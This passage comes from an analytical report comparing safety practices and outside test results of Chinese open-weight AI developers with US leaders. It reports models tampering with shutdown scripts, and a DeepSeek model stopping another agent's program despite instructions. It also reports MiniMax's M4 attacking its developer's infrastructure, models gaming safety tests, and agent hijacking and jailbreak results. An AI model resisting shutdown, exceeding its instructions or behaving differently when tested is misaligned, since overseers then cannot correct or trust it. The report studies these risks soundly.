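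For each danger, DeepSeek's staff must ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so, a distinction 刘 (2026) draws from the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Staff must also estimate how likely and severe each harm is, how uncertain their estimates are, and how much releasing the model adds to existing dangers.

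DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from the service it runs on its website and API. The filters on its servers do not come with the weights, so it requires staff to test every model it plans to release openly with those filters turned off. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that other people could run the model this way. The rule is sensible but incomplete, because people who download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and a test that only turns off the filters would miss that.

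DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of the remaining risk against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), and approval from its ethics committee |
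| L3 | Equal to the frontier or above it | A written internal record of a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, as well as committee approval |

A model can have a different tier for each danger, such as L3 for hacking and L1 for biology. This is better than a single overall score, which could hide one very dangerous ability behind several ordinary ones. For L2 models, DeepSeek will also consider releasing in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it promises not to go ahead. It can then delay the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

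The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card (a short document describing a model and its limits) with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. If DeepSeek keeps that promise, its future models will pass the SemiAnalysis test at launch.

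### What the policy leaves to judgement

The most important weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released. If the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the frontier models score 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases a model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, even though it is just as useful to criminals as before.

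One argument for this approach is that a new release adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model. But if several companies used the same rule, each release would make the next easier to justify, and models could become steadily more dangerous without any company having to study whether it had crossed a red line. DeepSeek tells its staff to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Staff might notice the problem this way, but that depends on how seriously they take the record for an L1 model.

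The strictest tier may also rarely apply, because a company that stays months behind the frontier will mostly produce L1 and L2 models. An L2 model can still be very dangerous, since it may have capabilities that frontier developers offered only through monitored services six months earlier.

It is also unclear how DeepSeek will measure the distance to a red line. 程 lists this among the policy's unsolved problems, along with whether DeepSeek will keep running tests without safeguards and how quickly it can respond to warning signs after a release. The safety margin for an L3 model only has to appear in an internal record, so outsiders may not be able to check it. The people who approve a release all work for DeepSeek, unless they decide to invite someone from outside. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

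The index's reviewers complain that leading companies' frameworks also lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release, and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. DeepSeek's policy shares some of these defects, but having a flawed policy is a smaller failing than having none.

### How far the index is now out of date

DeepSeek received its F for safety frameworks before it had published one. It has since published a policy that covers four dangers, including loss of control. The institute's advice to publish a framework is therefore partly out of date, as is its criticism that DeepSeek simply defers to government guidance on extreme risks.

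The new policy would probably raise DeepSeek's overall score only modestly. If the reviewers gave it a C−, the grade they gave Meta's framework, the score would rise by at most 0.28, from 0.47 to about 0.75. That would lift DeepSeek from an F to a D−, still behind Z.ai and Alibaba. The policy is also too new to be evidence of DeepSeek's conduct. The first real evidence will be the model card for its next major release.

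DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which bears on DeepSeek's F for risk assessment. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and it could not revise or veto the findings, which are good terms for a paid assessment. However, the index gives credit for outside testing before release, and the report appeared in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. The institute also recommended that DeepSeek adopt a whistleblower policy, which is separate from rules on model releases.

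MiniMax has also begun to disclose more. When it introduced its M4 model in early December, it withheld some abilities from the public version and offered them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports MiniMax's explanation that during testing and training, M4 broke cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, found serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response. Few developers publish findings this alarming about their own product. The findings also advertise the model's power, so MiniMax had more than one reason to announce them. The announced restriction applies to only one model, which is a smaller commitment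 than publishing rules for all future models.

The index covers Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral only as of June, when Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework and Mistral had not published a full one. Moonshot is harder to assess because the SemiAnalysis count gives combined totals for nine companies, without showing how many of the 31 results were Moonshot's.

### Whether unpublished means undone

A company may test its models thoroughly without publishing the results, perhaps for fear that they would help attackers, attract regulators or give rivals something to quote against it. Some testing of Chinese models does happen out of public view. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that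 CAICT's tests have found serious risks but that the institute mostly publishes results without naming the models. Chinese regulators also require security assessments that the public never sees. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which developers give some safety documents to officials rather than to the public.

A hypothetical calculation strengthens this objection. Suppose that Chinese developers tested half of the 857 models and published results for only 31. They would have tested about 398 of the 826 models without published results, or 48%, so learning that a model had no published results would lower the chance that it had been tested only from 50% to 48%. If developers published results for 90% of the models they tested, the chance would fall to about 9%. Missing results are strong evidence that a model wasn't tested only if developers usually publish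 their results. The SemiAnalysis count is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers disclose little, but weak evidence that they test little.

Some safety work, however, serves its purpose only when a company publishes it. Outsiders cannot take reassurance from a safety framework they haven't seen, or hold the company to it. Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish its framework and has not, so it broke the promise even if it has a good internal draft.

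For open-weight developers, publishing test results is also part of making a model safe to use. OpenAI can adjust its own filters when it finds a dangerous ability in a model it hosts, but thousands of other companies may host a model that DeepSeek gives away, and each has to decide which filters to add. They can decide better if they know what DeepSeek found. A follower that tests carefully but doesn't publish the results has done most of the work, but the people who run its model miss much of the benefit.

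## How do fast followers' models do in outside safety tests?

Fast followers' results in outside safety tests range from very poor to good, depending on the model and the danger. These tests help show how much safety work a developer has done, even when it has published no safety documents. Testers usually measure how often a model refuses to give dangerous help. They also try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Other tests cover attacks on the model's own users, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) follows them instead of the user's.

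### DeepSeek and Moonshot in CAISI's earlier tests

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

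The jailbreak result is more informative than the ratio of 12, because that ratio could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which would be very different problems. The jailbreak rates differ by 86 percentage points, and a few badly graded answers couldn't explain a gap that large.

CAISI's next reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot did not show whether the companies' safeguards had improved. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only for capability and censorship. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. Political slant matters to people who rely on a model for information, but it does not show whether the model helps criminals.

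CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost. CAISI estimated the model's success rate on a set of difficult hacking challenges at 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Weak hacking skills limit the harm a model can do, but they aren't evidence that its developer worked carefully on safety.

### GLM-5.2: good at refusing some things

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is much more useful because CAISI tested several kinds of protection separately. It compared GLM-5.2 on these tests with GPT-5.5, three versions of Anthropic's Opus, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Z.ai had not reported results for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

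The hijacking test put each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tested 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions for them. For each combination, it chose whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in trials against that model, then tried it in fresh scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Tailoring the attacks, as a real attacker could, made this test harder, but it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

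GLM-5.2 also did well on 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Each request counts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little on this test.

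GLM-5.2 stopped refusing when the work was practical and the request did not sound criminal. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. All the flaws were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model could send up to 300 messages per task, and it never refused to continue. Its true refusal rate on such tasks is clearly low but may not be zero, since a model that refused a quarter of them would still get through ten without a refusal about 6% of the time.

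Security researchers build the same attacks to fix flaws, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders. But GLM-5.2's safeguards do little to stop a criminal who describes the job in the same neutral words.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's willingness to help than of how dangerous its help would be.

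SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The harmful purpose was explicit in CAISI's 30 requests but may not have been in SaferAI's tasks, which would explain why GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's requests and none of SaferAI's. Both testers found that GLM-5.2 would do practical hacking work.

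### Kimi K3: more capable, with no effective barrier

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills together and published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table adds the American ExploitBench average from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

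| Hacking test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws that let the model run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulation is also easier to attack than many real networks because nobody defends it, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a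 route to the end.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The two institutes first reported their results before the model's weights were public, so they probably tested a hosted version. If so, any filters on that version did not block the attempts, unless Moonshot had turned them off for the test.

This assessment was unusually timely because it appeared four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, when Moonshot could still have used it to decide whether to go ahead.

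### What Chinese testers found

Like American officials, the Chinese government institute CAICT has found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In November 2025 it published full results from its tests of 15 coding models, rating two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, gives the details. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, and less than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks.

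CAICT's tests came shortly before CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. The two institutes serve rival governments and used different tests, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. But CAICT did not compare the Chinese models with American ones in these results, so its figures are evidence that the Chinese models were weakly protected, but not that they were less protected than American models.

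Customers also can't use these mostly anonymous ratings to choose a safer supplier. Ding's *ChinAI #351* (2026) counts nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's two could be the two high-risk ones or among the four safest. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Certificates would be more useful to buyers if CAICT also named the models that did badly.

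Chinese authorities have since started building their own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a state-led response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). These concerns matter to ordinary users, but they are quite different from the risk of biological weapons.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, also runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of that year, while safety against loss of control stagnated. It also reports that by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Overall risk can rise even as safeguards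 improve if models' capabilities grow faster than their protections.

For its November report, Concordia AI tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, much more closely. It examined the model in five areas (hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), with and without additional safeguards outside the model itself. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

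In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and it might help a user solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Its safety had improved substantially since April. For example, it was more likely than before to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

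The model's protection was much weaker against determined attackers. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses.

Concordia AI also tested whether the model would let people shut it down. Without guardrails, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety organisation, found similar behaviour in October in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

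A company that runs an agent can give that instruction, so the 39% figure overstates the danger in a well-run system. But in a long task among Fangcun AI's 34 evaluations, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun AI took no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek, so its finding that V4.1 Flash was safer than earlier V4 models on several tests supports the improvement that Concordia AI reported in work DeepSeek paid for.

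### How hosted safeguards affect the comparison

The largest problem with CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models is that only the American models had hosted safeguards, which CAISI turned on for some tests and off for others.

| What CAISI measured | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as hacking skill | Hosted, with the added safeguards turned off | Downloaded weights, no safeguards added |
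| Refusals and resistance to hijacking | Hosted, with the added safeguards turned on | Downloaded weights, no safeguards added |

All the models kept the safeguards their developers had trained into them, so the capability comparison is roughly fair. But the refusal tests compare a whole American service with a Chinese model on its own. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards and security.

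CAISI's choice is right for assessing the risk from criminals, who can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. The results may even understate this risk, since CAISI did not test versions with the trained safeguards removed. But the comparison may be unfair as a measure of how much care Z.ai takes, because it leaves out any protection that Z.ai adds to its own service.

Concordia AI's results give a rough idea of how much those additions can matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro tampered with the shutdown script in 12% of cases with guardrails on and 40% without them. The guardrails also raised its scores for resisting jailbreaks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI rated the model with guardrails on at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

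These gains are large, but they probably don't account for the whole gap that CAISI found in 2025. In DeepSeek's best result, hosted safeguards made a difference of about 47 points. If they lowered the American models' rate by as much, to 8%, they would explain a little over half of the 86-point difference in answers to malicious requests. This comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tests, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the models' own training.

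CAISI could separate the effect of the model from that of the service by measuring refusals in GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, or in American models with the added safeguards off. It already had versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without those safeguards for its capability tests. Testing open-weight American models would also help. CAISI used OpenAI's gpt-oss as a comparison model in September 2025, but the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed.

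### Who is doing the testing

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A government that wants companies to buy American models has a reason to publicise Chinese failures. CAISI's evaluations also leave out Mistral, the obvious non-Chinese comparison.

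Even so, the political framing gives more reason to distrust CAISI's press release than its measurements, some of which favor the fast followers. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also committed to its overall set of tests for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not simply report only the unflattering results.

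Some models also recognise tests and may behave better in them. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both noticed this problem in DeepSeek's models, and Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that it is now nearly as common in Chinese models as in American ones.

### An uneven gap that is narrowing in places

The gap between fast followers and the leaders varies widely by type of danger. GLM-5.2 comes closest to the leaders on hijacking and openly malicious hacking requests, and is furthest behind on practical hacking work and biology. It protects its users better than it protects other people, as one would expect if customers pay mainly for their own safety. But DeepSeek's 2025 models did badly at both, so this pattern doesn't hold for all fast followers.

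The shortfall also appears against an older American model. CAISI's comparison models included Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched at hacking, and UK AISI also found the two similar on its narrow hacking tasks. But GLM-5.2 lacked a barrier comparable to Opus 4.6's on sensitive biology questions.

Fast followers also differ from one another. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, publishes an index of resistance to jailbreaks and to malicious instructions planted in text. In July 2026 it scored Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 46.58, MiniMax-M2 at about 80 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 81.13. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 93.08. GLM-5.2's low score is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that it was probably more robust than other open-weight models, although the two used different attacks and CAISI's safeguard tests did not include Qwen for comparison.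 CAISI describes its method in more detail, so its result for GLM-5.2 deserves more weight, but the index is a reason not to treat Z.ai as typical of Chinese developers.

The leaders' models are not secure either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A follower with weak defences therefore has to worry about attacks invented for the leaders' models as well as those aimed at its own.

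The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from tests that compare successive models from the same developer. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both found DeepSeek's later models safer than its earlier ones. GLM-5.2 also did far better on hijacking tests than DeepSeek did in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of a trend because the companies and tests differ. There is less evidence for Moonshot. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent cyber offence, and three months later, in October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was curbing it.

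The summer's tests show no sign that the gap is narrowing on practical hacking help. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had safeguards that prevented such help, and Kimi K3, released a month later, was more dangerous. In the joint tests, it scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 24% and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

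## Is low-cost copying the cause of the gap?

Low-cost copying probably explains only part of the gap in safety work between fast followers and the leaders. xAI spends on the leaders' scale and still failed the AI Safety Index, while MiniMax, a low-cost follower, has matched Anthropic in at least one set of outside tests. Other possible explanations are money, law, model strength, open weights and company culture. The evidence can count against some of these, but they overlap too much to separate cleanly.

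### What nine companies can show

On the index's scale, where an A is 4.0, the three leaders average 2.32. The well-funded latecomers, xAI and Meta, average 0.99, and the low-cost followers, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.64. Alibaba is rich enough to count as a well-funded latecomer, and moving it to that group changes the lower two averages to 0.95 and 0.56. Either way, the largest drop is between the leaders and everyone else. If low-cost copying were the main cause of poor safety work, xAI and Meta should score close to the leaders, but they score much closer to the followers.

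The remaining difference between latecomers and followers could easily be due to chance. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies that are not leaders, three (Meta with xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba) do at least as well as the well-funded latecomers, xAI and Meta, so a random pair would do so one time in five. Almost all of the latecomers' advantage comes from Meta, since xAI's 0.65 is practically the same as the followers' average.

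Luck probably doesn't explain the leaders' advantage. If being a leader had nothing to do with the scores, these three companies would have had a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. But the leaders differ from the other companies in several ways.

| Company | Spends on the leaders' scale | Home | Gives away its main models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | US | No | 2.66 |
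| OpenAI | Yes | US | No | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | US owner | No | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | US | Did for years | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | China | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Could afford to | China | Many of them | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | US | Older ones | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | China | Yes | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | France | Mostly | 0.33 |

The sample includes no low-cost followers that are American or that keep their main models closed. Companies of either kind would help show whether money, country or open weights matters most. The table also leaves much of the difference in scores unexplained. Z.ai and DeepSeek have the same entries in every column, yet their scores differ by 0.41, which is more than the difference between the latecomers and the followers.

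### Money

xAI is the best evidence that money alone does not produce safety work. Between the December 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, it fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Neither company was short of money. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

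Rich Chinese companies don't publish safety results more often than poorer ones. In SemiAnalysis' count, five start-ups published safety results for 6.3% of their releases, compared with 2% for the giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. But the number of models each company releases distorts these percentages. A giant that releases a model in twelve sizes and publishes results for only the largest gets credit for one release in twelve.

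The two percentages and the total of 31 results imply that the start-ups published about 20 results for 320 releases, and the giants about 11 for 540. If each company had released only ten important models, and all the results were for those, the start-ups would have results for 40% of their important models and the giants for about 28%. The start-ups' lead is therefore much smaller than it looks, but there is no sign that the giants used their wealth to publish more tests.

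Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but has almost the same index score, which is also evidence against the idea that the fixed costs of safety work are the main obstacle.

Thorough safety work may still require money, even if money doesn't guarantee it. No company with a small budget scored above a D− in the summer 2026 edition, or above a D in the one before. DeepSeek should be a useful test of this. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that the company was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. A $30 million programme would take 0.25% of that. Two months later, DeepSeek published its first rules for releasing models. The timing fits the money explanation, but DeepSeek's models were also getting stronger, which could have prompted the rules too.

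### Country and law

The three companies that failed the index come from the United States, China and France, so poor safety work is not limited to one country. Among the companies behind the leaders, the two American ones average 0.99, the three Chinese ones average 0.74, and Mistral scores 0.33. Mistral came last even though the European Union has led in regulating AI safety. However, some of what Mistral tells European officials never becomes public, so the index may miss work that the law requires.

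Law seems to have more influence on whether companies publish safety frameworks. By June 2026, all five American companies had published one, but none of the other four had published a full one. The institute notes that American companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the subject. Z.ai and Mistral made the same promise in Seoul as the American companies, so the promise alone was evidently not enough. But law can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before any of these state laws existed.

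The index's reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation and that the companies showed little leadership of their own. If so, the law may be raising standards only for the dangers it covers. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tests models with a benchmark that follows a government standard for AI services. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's five areas: discrimination, violations of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and security requirements for specific services. None of these headings mentions hacking or biological weapons, which may help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− for current harms but an F for risk assessment.

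### Model strength

A company might reasonably put off expensive safety work until its models are strong enough to be dangerous. Some followers seem to add safety work as they approach the frontier. MiniMax withheld some of M4's abilities after the model attacked the company's infrastructure, and DeepSeek's new rules are stricter for models that rival the best available. Anthropic also responded when its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself, adding safeguards to Fable 5, the model it later released to the public.

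But relative to the ability of their models, the followers started safety work later than the leaders did. When Anthropic published its first safety framework, its best model was much weaker than R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and took almost two years to publish comparable rules. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models and had no effective barrier against being used for it. Model strength may therefore affect when a follower begins safety work, but it doesn't explain why followers did less than the leaders had done with weaker models.

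### Open weights

Open weights explain part of the gap in safeguards, because people who download a model do not get the filters that the developer runs on its hosted version. Mistral thinks the index penalises open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral's reply that businesses using open models can build in the controls they need. Mistral also argues that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

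Mistral's objection is fair for some of the 37 indicators. For example, one is whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which no company can do once the weights are public. But a company that releases its weights can still test for dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Mistral got an F in five of the six areas, including governance, where open weights should make little difference.

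Open weights also make testing before release more important, yet the four companies that rely on them most all failed risk assessment.

### Founders' beliefs and company culture

Culture could explain why otherwise similar companies behave differently. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic warned about the dangers of advanced AI before their companies had products to sell. According to the index, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them.

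xAI is an awkward case for this explanation. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but the reviewers found no evidence that his company does any continuing work on extreme risks. The institute also found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what their companies do. What founders say is therefore a weak guide to how much safety work their companies will do.

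People often infer a company's culture from the behaviour that they want the culture to explain. If our evidence that xAI has a weak safety culture is that it does little testing, we can't then use that culture to explain the lack of testing. Separate evidence would help, such as whether staff can raise concerns without being punished. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the reviewers criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of it.

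Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent voices on catastrophic AI risk, so they might favour companies that share their worries. Such a preference should matter most in the existential safety area, but even the leaders averaged only about a D there. Leaving that area out would widen the gap between leaders and followers slightly, from 1.68 to about 1.8.

### Does distillation remove safeguards?

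Copying could also reduce safety directly, however much the developer spends. A model trained on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation, might gain the stronger model's abilities but become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after distillation.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. The researchers gave this model, the original Llama, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini several thousand harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of responses it judged safe.

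| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 after distillation from R1 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

Distillation made Llama less safe on all four tests, but Llama was already far behind o3-mini. On cyberattacks, distillation accounts for only 4.8 of the 58.6 points between the distilled model and o3-mini. The exception is the code test, where distillation accounts for 27.2 of the 52.2 points. The distilled model was trained on outputs from R1, which was less safe than the original Llama on every test.

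Results from China Unicom are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after distillation from R1. Four became 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points worse at recognising risky content, while the other two improved by 2.9 and 7.3 points. When the team asked the models risky questions directly, harmful answers became less common in four models and more common in two. In the smallest model, the share of harmful answers fell from 15.8% to 7.1%.

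The team then trained the models on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy at recognising risky content rose by 10.7 points and refusals by 18.4 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples for the distillation, about 16 times as many. A developer that wants to repair this kind of damage can therefore do so cheaply, though the result may not carry over to hacking or biology, because the training data addressed some of the same subjects as the test, such as discrimination.

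Distillation may also be no worse for safety than other ways of teaching a model to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with versions that had not received this training. The share of toxic output was 17.7% for the models without reasoning training, 20.3% after distillation, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after training on written examples of reasoning. Distilled models also leaked less private information. In one test that encouraged leaks, the rate fell from 96.5% to 49.7%.

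However, distilled models scored 20% for safety on adversarial prompts, compared with 80% for the ordinary versions. Some of these differences may arise because the models were imperfectly matched. In part of their analysis, Kini and colleagues compare a distilled model with a general-purpose version of Qwen, but China Unicom's team lists a version specialised in mathematics as that model's starting point.

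DeepSeek's R1 also shows that safety can change without distillation from a rival. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that R1 was 12.8 points worse than V3 at recognising risky content, but its refusal rate on risky questions was 7.8 points higher.

### What the student learns from its teacher

Some of the damage comes from further training of any kind. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each one to imitate a larger model from the same family, using only harmless instructions. They also trained copies on the same instructions without a larger model to imitate. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark, HarmBench.

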